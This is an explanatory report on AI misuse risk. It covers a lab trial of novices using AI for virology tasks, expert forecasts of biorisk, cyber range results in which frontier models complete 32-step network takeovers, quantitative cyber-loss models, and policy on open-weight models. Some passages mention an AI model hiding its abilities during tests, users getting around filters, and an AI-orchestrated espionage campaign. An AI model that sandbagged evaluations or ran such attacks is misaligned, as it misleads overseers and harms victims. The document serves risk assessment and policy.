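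Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered its primary endpoint, the main result they would judge it by, as the share of people who completed all three core tasks. That share was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% with only the internet. The table shows how many people this was in each group and the ratio between the groups' success rates, where 1 means no difference.

| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
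|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Using a pipette | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

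The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, which had a representative on the advisory board. The organisers consulted funders on parts of the design, but the funders had no authority over it. The endpoint and analysis were registered in advance, and the assessors did not know which group each participant was in, which made it hard for anyone to influence the main result.

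### What nine successes can show

Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had done so, the ratio would have been about 1.2 instead of 0.79, and the result would have been that AI users did slightly better. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio is wide, and the data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

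If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI 76% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when this figure is below 5%. With five successes in the internet group, 13 of the 77 AI users would have had to succeed to reach that threshold. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the trial would still have reported "no significant difference".

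The trial had fewer successes than the organisers had planned for. They had assumed that 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it, or about 14 people against 31, and the trial had a 90% chance of detecting a gap of that size. At the success rate they observed, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

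The trial is more informative about absolute numbers. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points fewer successes with AI to 6.9 points more, which excludes the 22-point gain that the organisers had planned for. This gives some reassurance that mid-2025 models would not turn a large share of novices into capable virologists, but much less reassurance about a few rare successes, because a 6.9-point gain would still mean 69 extra successes among a thousand novices.

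Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true figure is above 1. The pooled estimate is more precise because many people succeeded at the easier tasks, but it deserves less weight than the registered endpoint because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. For the three core tasks together, the same model gives 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. This is lower than the figure of about 2.9 that a regulator would get by multiplying the single-task gain across three tasks (1.42³).

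Other results also lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded at this task with AI and 40 of 64 without. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of several comparisons and the researchers did not correct for that. At 21 of the 22 stages into which the researchers divided the work, more people reached the stage with AI than without. These 21 results are far from independent, because anyone who reaches a late stage of a task has also passed its earlier ones.

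### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing or watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think AI was less helpful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. But 42 of the 76 people without AI managed to grow cells, a task the organisers had expected to be hard for anyone without a mentor. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, and that biosecurity professionals should not rely on inexperience for protection.

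A reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), points to bad advice as well. It looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose materials before starting the hands-on work. The trial's records suggested that 56 AI users had chosen correctly and that only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded. But many of the 56 had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues count just 29 people whose last attempt could have worked, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' mistakes.

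This matters for policy because developers can correct bad advice much faster than novices can acquire practical skill. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. But better advice on a choice made at a computer is not evidence that novices would succeed more often in the laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

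The trial could also have underestimated the help available from AI in 2025. Participants could use AI only during sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to it. A determined person might practise for longer and learn to ask better questions, though Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells. In other respects, the trial was easier than working outside it would be, because it supplied a laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and never required anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It did not test whether participants could work with, produce or release a dangerous pathogen.

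The trial also took four people over a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to one of its senior authors, writing for the research nonprofit METR (2026). Money was less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. But a benchmark can be reused on each new model, while repeating the trial would require new participants. The author proposes a trial every six months to check whether benchmark scores still predict what people can do. The UK has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The public money alone would pay for dozens of trials at $1.9 million each.

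### What forecasters expected

No laboratory trial can show how many people would attempt an attack, so researchers have asked experts to estimate the overall risk. For the 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. It asked them to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. If such an epidemic killed 100,000 people, expected deaths would rise from 300 to 1,500 a year.

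Hindustan Times reports that the latest models match such teams on the Virology Capabilities Test. This does not establish that the risk has already risen fivefold, because that estimate depends on what the experts thought a high test score would mean in practice, and many experts misjudged this. Before the results of Active Site's trial came out, the institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although the groups were too small to prove that virologists forecast worse than the others.

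Sixty-five of these people answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nearly half did not change their estimates, and nine people raised theirs. The change was small given how much the results surprised them, but it is defensible if laboratory skill is only one of several things that keep attacks rare. When asked to imagine a repeat in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters raised their median estimate only to 0.7%. David Manheim, who founded a research association on long-term risks, gives one possible reason in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, saying that most people "don't want to do terrorism".

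Lawmakers should not write these medians into a law as if they were measurements. In the first round of the survey about the trial, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The outbreak question also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with novices using chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates made without past data also largely applies here.

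### Safeguards when nobody can rule out the danger

AI companies took precautions before the trial ended. In July 2025, OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had already added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on similar grounds. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tightened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons.

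In 2026 Anthropic judged that its models had reached CB-1, its threshold for significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Outsiders cannot check the CB-1 judgement against a laboratory trial of those models, because none has been published. Trials relevant to CB-2 would involve expert teams working on novel designs. METR says these would be substantially harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and there is no established protocol for measuring success.

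The case for acting on "we cannot rule it out" rests on timing and on the consequences of a mistake. Companies have days or weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, while a trial takes months. METR adds that safeguards also take months to build, so a company that waits for proof may have none ready when the proof arrives. If a company adds a filter that wasn't needed, some users get needless refusals and it can loosen the filter later, but leaving out a filter that was needed could lead to an epidemic. As early as 2023, Soice and colleagues argued in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* that the consequences of failure were arguably too severe to take chances. They wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which they expected to harm little except research in the affected fields.

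That exception is part of the case against. Some scientists told the New York Times that tighter restrictions could hold back medical discoveries, and a refusal that is a nuisance to most people may stop a virologist's work. There is also a logical problem, because no trial can rule out every possible benefit from AI. Suppose that AI makes no difference at all and that a share p of novices succeed either way. For the 95% interval to exclude a ratio above R about half the time, each group needs roughly

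n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (1.96 / ln R)²

people. With p at 6.6%, excluding a 1.5-fold improvement takes about 660 people per group, and excluding a 1.1-fold improvement takes about 12,000. A company that says it cannot rule out uplift, without saying how much, has set a condition that no affordable experiment could ever meet. It could keep its safeguards forever on that basis, or drop them whenever it decided that the remaining doubt was too small to matter.

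The rule works better with a numerical threshold. A developer could commit to safeguards unless the evidence excludes, say, a doubling of novices' success at the core tasks, and state in advance which tests would count and when it would repeat them. By that standard, the 2025 trial would have justified keeping the safeguards, since its interval for the core tasks extends to 2.62. It would not have justified banning the models, because no one had measured their contribution to an actual attack, and a filter that people can't easily get around might remove much of the danger with far fewer downsides.

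Even a temporary safeguard depends on the developer being able to change the model's protections after release. METR accepts a few months of higher risk between trials only if the developer can do this and misuse is unlikely in the meantime. A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters after a bad result, but once it has published the weights, it cannot tighten them on copies that other people have downloaded.

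## AI-assisted cyberattacks: from capability tests to estimates of harm

Risk analysts have two advantages when they study computer crime rather than biological weapons. An AI agent can carry out a complete practice attack by itself, so testers need neither novices nor a laboratory. Criminals also attack real organisations all the time, so some record of the losses exists. If analysts can use test scores to estimate expected financial losses for any AI hazard, they should be able to do it for this one. Researchers attempted this in 2025 and 2026. Their best data cover practice attacks and past losses, and they rely on expert judgement for most of the steps in between.

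### A practice attack in 32 steps

A cyber range is a practice network that imitates an organisation's computers, so that people or AI agents can attack it without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, uses one modelled on a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps and ends with control of the whole network. The range tests whether an agent can keep going through a long task in which later steps depend on earlier ones, which a quiz about computer security does not test.

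*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the results for six models. Most come from AISI's evaluations, but the GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
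| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

In an earlier evaluation, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The average of 22 steps may well come from that evaluation. If it comes from the later one, in which 6 of 10 attempts were complete, the other 4 stopped after an average of about 7 steps.

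Complete attacks can appear suddenly even if skill improves smoothly. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent has the same independent chance s of completing each one. It would then finish the attack with probability s^32, which is about 3% when s is 90%, 19% when s is 95%, and 60% when s is 98.4%. This is only a rough guide, because real steps differ in difficulty and agents tend to get stuck at particular ones. A regulator who counted only complete attacks would have seen no progress until April 2026, although the average number of steps completed had been rising for months.

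Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Six successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and three in ten with 7% to 65%, so chance could explain the apparent doubling between the two evaluations of Mythos Preview. Anterola and colleagues estimate a success rate below 5% for the recent models that never finished. That is too confident, because ten failures are compatible with a rate of up to 26%, by the same calculation as for the hospital's letters.

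The results also depend on how many tokens (words or pieces of words) a model can process per attempt. The limit was 100 million for most of the models in the table, but 10 million for GPT-4o. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts and colleagues, 2026), AISI's study of the range, found gains of up to 59% when the limit rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails at one limit may therefore succeed for someone willing to pay for more tokens.

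### What a practice network leaves out

The range gives every agent the same way into the network, so the results are comparable but provide little evidence of whether an agent could find its own way in. No defenders watch the network, cut off suspicious accounts or repair weaknesses during the attack, and the network contains nothing worth stealing. A criminal also has to choose a victim who can pay, collect the money and avoid arrest, and an agent could be excellent at the 32 steps but no help with those tasks.

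Other things the test leaves out could make real attacks more likely to succeed. A skilled person could rescue an agent that gets stuck, and a hospital with old software and nobody on duty at night may be easier to attack than AISI's network. Without further evidence, nobody can convert a 60% completion rate on that network into the probability that an attack on a company will succeed.

### Six steps from a score to a loss

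Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to make that conversion explicit. Most of the same researchers, at the organisation SaferAI, then tried it on cybercrime with outside specialists, as Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, report. The method has six steps:

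1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.
3. Estimate these quantities for a world without useful AI.
4. Pick indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how the quantities would change if an AI system reached a given score.
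6. Combine the estimates and their uncertainty in a simulation, which produces a spread of possible yearly losses.

The researchers listed attackers, targets and attacks, which could be combined in 560 ways, and kept nine of the combinations. These range from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers favoured kinds of attack that had happened before, which suits a forecast for the next year better than one for the next decade.

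The model also divides the chance of success into stages, using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker objectives. If every stage is necessary, it multiplies their conditional probabilities, as in the hospital's risk model. If an attacker has two independent ways through a stage, with chances p and q, the chance that at least one works is p + q − pq. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2, that is 0.44, so a model that left out either route would underestimate the attacker's chance of getting through.

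The researchers based their estimates for a world without AI on crime statistics, case studies and a specialist's review of each scenario. They tested one reviewer by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities they sent him, as well as the reasons given for those three, and he objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. One reviewer and three errors are weak evidence for that conclusion, especially since smaller mistakes would be harder to spot.

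The study used two of about two dozen security benchmarks as indicators of AI capability. Cybench contains 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither measures skill at deceiving people, yet AI at the time appeared to raise the risk most in the phishing scenario. That finding must be based largely on the estimators' general view of what AI can write.

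The indicators also become outdated quickly. In late 2025, the researchers put the best available performance on Cybench at 55% of tasks and treated a model that could solve all of them as a future case. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were excluding Cybench as an indicator because top models scored about 93%. BountyBench remained much harder, so models have nearly reached only the Cybench part of that future case.

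### Asking experts, and asking a model to imitate them

No data link a benchmark score to the number of ransomware attacks (in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment), so the fifth step depends on expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting judgements. Experts assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably do, then estimate, for example, the chance that a criminal group with that system would get through a given stage of an attack. For each estimate, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within the range. They first answer alone, then discuss their reasons with experienced forecasters as moderators, and then answer alone again.

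Experts answer alone first so that a confident speaker doesn't influence everyone's initial estimates, and the discussion then lets them correct misunderstandings. The process is slow, and even a single scenario, ransomware against small businesses, required 50 estimates from each expert per round. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. One gave an estimate with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently having ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

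For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five invented cybersecurity experts. The same model's Cybench score had set the level of "current" AI, so it was in effect estimating the danger of a model like itself. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If two are each 70% lower, the expected loss is 91% lower. The increase in total risk based on the human panel's estimates was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The comparison cannot establish that the humans were right, because even if the two groups had agreed, they could have shared the same mistake.

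The simulation in the last step picks an expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, the average of the range is

mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where m is the best guess and a and b are lower and upper limits that the modellers fit to the expert's answers. Suppose the damage per attack has limits of £1 million and £15 million and a best guess of £2 million. The mean is £4 million. If someone else gives the same best guess but an upper limit of £3 million, the mean drops to £2 million. The expected damage has halved although the best guess is the same.

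AI at late-2025 capability raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it for ransomware against large firms and for state espionage. The simulated experts argued that AI tools of the time would get in skilled attackers' way. Murray and colleagues found that the language model simulating the experts also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowered the average for the reason just described. At least part of the apparent reduction in those two scenarios therefore comes from how the language model expressed uncertainty.

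The researchers again estimated substantially higher losses when they assumed an AI system could completely solve both benchmarks. No single quantity explained the increases across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers and consider comparisons more useful. However, even the comparisons are weakly supported, because the human panel worked on only one of the nine scenarios.

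### Which assumption drives the result

To illustrate how such a model behaves, suppose criminal gangs attack a country's hospitals, and AI brings in a few more gangs, lets each gang make more attempts and makes each attempt more likely to succeed.

| | Gangs | Attempts per gang each year | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 50 | 2% | £5 million | £100 million |
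| With AI | 25 | 80 | 3% | £5 million | £300 million |

The marginal risk is £200 million a year. Each change looks modest, but together they triple the loss (1.25 × 1.6 × 1.5 = 3). Murray and colleagues divide the increase among the factors using a method that, for a simple product, compares their logarithms. The extra attempts account for 43% of the rise, the better success rate for 37% and the extra gangs for 20%.

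Suppose the experts are unsure about all four inputs. The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the other three at their values with AI.

| Input | Plausible range | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 20 to 30 | £240 million to £360 million |
| Attempts per gang | 60 to 400 | £225 million to £1,500 million |
| Success rate | 2% to 4% | £200 million to £400 million |
| Loss per success | £4 million to £6 million | £240 million to £360 million |

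The number of attempts matters most in this estimate because the experts know least about it. Cyber range tests mainly help estimate the success rate, so a better range would do little to narrow the estimate. The health ministry would learn more by counting attempts on its own hospitals.

The table also treats the inputs as independent. In practice, a higher success rate would probably attract more gangs, which would increase the loss, while more attacks would lead hospitals to improve their defences. If those defences cut the success rate to 1%, the loss with AI would return to £100 million. The SaferAI model includes neither effect. It leaves out new defences on the grounds that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders, which is plausible for a small hospital but less so for a bank.

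### What threat intelligence adds

Information about how many attacks real criminals attempt, and with what tools, comes from threat intelligence, the evidence about attackers that security companies, governments and AI developers collect. Disclosures such as Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) provide evidence that an attacker with a purpose and real targets chose to use AI, which tests on a cyber range cannot provide.

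Murray and colleagues cite the campaign as a sign that AI is already increasing cyber risk. A single campaign can't establish that, since the attackers might have achieved as much with ordinary tools, and nobody knows how many similar groups tried AI and gave up. But it fits poorly with the SaferAI estimate, published a month later, that AI lowered the risk of espionage by the most capable states. If the attackers belonged to that class, the disclosure would be a good reason to have human experts assess the espionage scenario.

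Developers' reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks are hard to check from outside. A developer can see what users asked its model to do, but may not see what happened inside a victim's network. The victim may see what happened there but not what the attacker asked the model to do, and may prefer to say nothing, to protect its reputation. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes. The developer also has mixed motives, because reporting a campaign it disrupted advertises its vigilance and its model's power as well as the danger. To verify a report, a regulator would want the developer's logs, technical traces from the victims' networks and at least one victim willing to confirm them.

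Larger collections of incidents make the evidence less dependent on any single case. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real instances of AI use in cyberattacks. It identifies bottlenecks, defined as steps that consume at least 10% of an attacker's resources, and measures how much AI reduces the resources each one requires. This method avoids guessing probabilities, but it doesn't estimate total expected losses, and the collection includes only detected attacks.

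Threat intelligence could also test a risk model after the fact. In one SaferAI scenario, ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data would increase substantially once AI can solve all of BountyBench. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for intelligence firms to notice. If no increase came, that would count against the model. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI systems, criminals' business methods and defences would all have changed in the meantime.

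### A worldwide bill of $68 billion

Anterola and colleagues extend the calculation to cybercrime worldwide. They start from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and data on security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion, so the result depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

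They then divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, assume that AI increases the number of attempts at each by between 2% and 20%, and estimate how often the additional attempts succeed. They estimate that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause an additional $67.9 billion of harm a year.

Most of this estimate does not depend on the model's results on AISI's range. About $49.7 billion comes from phishing and other crimes that need little skill, and the total would still be $49.9 billion for a model that never finished the range's 32 steps. Completing all 32 steps in six in ten attempts adds $18 billion, on the assumption that the model would succeed against real companies as often as it did on an undefended practice network.

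Anterola and colleagues also estimate that success rate by multiplying the stage probabilities they borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. They acknowledge the conflict but do not resolve it. At 8.4%, the $18 billion would fall to about $2.5 billion and the total to about $52 billion.

The assumed increases in attempts are the researchers' own placeholders, and the calculation leaves out any benefit of AI to defenders. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the additional low-skill crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Under all these changes, public access to such a model could still add more than $1 billion of harm a year, but only if AI increases the number of attempts by roughly the amount the researchers assume.

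### The objection of false precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion looks like a measurement, and a minister who quotes it in a speech is unlikely to mention the placeholders behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates made without past data is weaker for phishing, which happens constantly, than for the disasters they had in mind or for an attack that shuts down a country's power supply, which has few precedents. The objection also applies to the link between higher benchmark scores and more crime, which every one of these models depends on.

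The modellers reply that an official who calls the risk "significant" without giving numbers has still guessed how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, but nobody can inspect that guess. Murray and colleagues argue that published figures let experts find exactly where they disagree. It is also much easier to show that a forecast was wrong if it predicted a tenfold rise in damage rather than a "significant" one.

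This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but a weaker reason to trust the estimate they produce. The modellers need sufficiently accurate measurements of losses to make the correction they hope for. An extra $67.9 billion is only 14% of a baseline whose uncertainty spans a factor of ten, so nobody would notice it in the totals. A consistent yearly survey of victims might detect it, and would be useful even without a risk model.

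Two known weaknesses would make the estimates too low. First, experts who give a range for average damage tend to leave out rare attacks that cost far more than the rest. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling these attacks separately. Second, the calculations assume that tests capture an AI model's full ability. If testers fail to bring that ability out, or the AI model hides it, the same error lowers the estimate for every scenario. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would outweigh every other input if the risk model included it.

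A compromise is to use broad categories. Touzet and colleagues describe how the United Kingdom's National Risk Register places risks as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact. The categories also rest on assumptions, but they discourage readers from treating $67.9 billion as meaningfully different from $55.9 billion, the total with GPT-5.5's completion rate.

### Turning estimates into thresholds

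In some industries, regulators set a numerical limit on risk. American aviation rules, for example, require that failures which would prevent safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues suggest a similar system for AI, in which developers would have to model their risks, independent experts would audit those risk models, and regulators would compare the results with a tolerance set in advance. They also found that all five industries they studied, including aviation and nuclear power, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst failures. Without such guarantees for AI, a risk threshold would have to rely much more heavily on the estimates.

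Companies' own cyber thresholds mostly concern capability, but they differ. OpenAI's "High" level applies when a model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, while Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional harm at severe scale. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without having set a threshold. When GPT-5.5 completed two of ten practice attacks in April 2026, OpenAI classified it as High and introduced safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed six, but Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply. It could still take precautions, though no cyber rule set in advance required them.

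Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers be required, at a minimum, to strengthen safeguards once a model's rate of complete attacks on the 32-step range is distinguishable from zero, at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and with the number of attempts set beforehand. They base this threshold on the change from no complete attacks to some, and say the justification would hold even if their dollar figures were wrong. Avoiding reliance on those figures is sensible, given how uncertain they are.

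Their statistical rule, however, does not prevent one lucky attempt from deciding the result, as they intended. It requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above zero, which is always true after a single success with the type of interval they specify. One complete attack in ten attempts gives a lower end of 0.25% and would trigger the rule. A stricter version could require a lower end above 5%, but a model would then need three successes in ten to trigger it, and GPT-5.5 would not have done so. More attempts would help with both problems. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all fifty.

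Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to set a quantitative minimum. Cybercrime offers rough data on attempts, success rates and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check estimates of these quantities. No biological test both covers the whole path to harm and allows outsiders to repeat it, and models already score near the maximum on some tests of written knowledge. The researchers therefore specify what a future threshold should measure, above all how much AI helps at the practical stages, and leave its value open until experts have produced estimates.

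For AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold is based on the rate of progress instead of an estimate of harm. Progress must be at least five times as fast as a company's past trend over at least three months. Calculated from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times as fast as the earlier trend. The threshold is easier to audit than a forecast of losses, but it can detect an acceleration only after it has happened, and faster progress might come from extra computing power instead of AI.

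Thresholds also need to account for who can use a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor, set at 1 for public access through a developer's servers. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of that level to bring the $67.9 billion estimate below $1 billion. The $1 billion benchmark comes from SB 53, where it refers to damage from a single incident. The estimate adds up a year of mostly small crimes, so a total above $1 billion would not show that a model could cause a catastrophe as the law defines one.

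No published measurements show whether any developer's safeguards achieve such a reduction. Auditors would need to know how often false identities pass a company's checks, how often users get around its filters, and how often attackers take over legitimate accounts. The SaferAI model assumes that attackers have full access, so it does not estimate the effect of safeguards. Anterola and colleagues set the factor at 2 for open-weight models because users can copy them and remove their protections, but this number is also a guess, and it does not account for what criminals could already do with the open-weight models they have.

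## Open-weight models: judging risk against what already exists

Estimating how much a new open-weight model adds to crime requires knowing what criminals can already do. The US government faced this problem in 2024, after President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to review the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models. *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA's request for comment, gave the public 30 days to respond. In July the agency advised against restrictions for the time being and proposed a way to determine whether the country would need them later.

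### A decision to keep watching

NTIA considered three approaches in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*. The government could restrict the weights, keep evaluating the models while building the capacity to respond, or accept and promote openness. NTIA chose continued evaluation, finding the evidence insufficient to determine either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. This formally left both questions open, but in practice it favoured openness, because developers could go on publishing weights.

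Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) reports that the NTIA admitted it had "relatively little insight" into future models. The agency also wrote that the marginal risk would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of their performance. The second problem is more serious, because better benchmarks would not supply the missing facts about attackers, defences and the other tools that attackers could use.

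The agency's plan has three stages. In the first, according to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the government would collect evidence by encouraging standards, compelling audits and disclosures if appropriate, supporting research on safety and capabilities, and maintaining a set of risk indicators and thresholds. The audits and disclosures would also cover closed models, which makes sense because measuring what openness adds requires comparing open models with closed ones. The government would then evaluate the evidence, partly by measuring how long open models take to catch up with leading closed ones. Finally, it would act, using policy responses prepared in advance for different risk scenarios.

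The government has since made the most progress on evaluation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, develops tests and runs them with other federal agencies. Its mandate to test foreign models comes from President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models did better in performance, cost and security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called this an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI", according to MeriTalk. One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was also open-weight, so the comparison is better evidence about the two countries than about the effects of openness.

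CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by more than 1,000% since January 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This is useful evidence of how widely the models have spread, but download counts don't show what people do with them.

The last stage, acting on the evidence, is less developed. In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed frontier models, but The Next Web reports in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that it does not yet cover open ones. Developers have done little to make up for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one met all four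 evaluation practices it proposes for such models, and most met none.

### Six steps, applied to phishing

A few months before NTIA reported, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had proposed a way to analyse marginal risk. Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists. Applied to phishing emails sent to a hospital's staff, they might run as follows:

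1. Specify the threat. A gang downloads an open-weight model, has it write messages that seem to come from the payroll office, and uses the passwords it collects to steal patient records.
2. Establish the existing risk. The gang could also copy an old scam, write its own messages or give a closed model an innocent-sounding request. The analyst needs to know how many passwords it would steal in these ways.
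3. Examine the existing defences. The hospital may have a mail filter and a second login check. The login check works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. With the staff's consent, the hospital could send them harmless test messages, some written by people, some with a closed model and some with the open one, and compare how many recipients enter a password. A single convincing AI-written email would prove little, since a person could write one too.
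5. Judge how hard it is to defend against the added risk. If the model mainly lets the gang send more messages, a filter that detects bulk mail may be enough. Such a filter would do less against messages tailored to each nurse, but the login check would still help.
6. State the uncertainty and the assumptions. The analyst might be assuming that the gang can afford the computers to run the model, or that staff behave normally during a test.

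On these facts, the marginal risk could be small even if the model writes excellent phishing emails. But it could be large if the gang could not previously afford to write a separate message for each employee.

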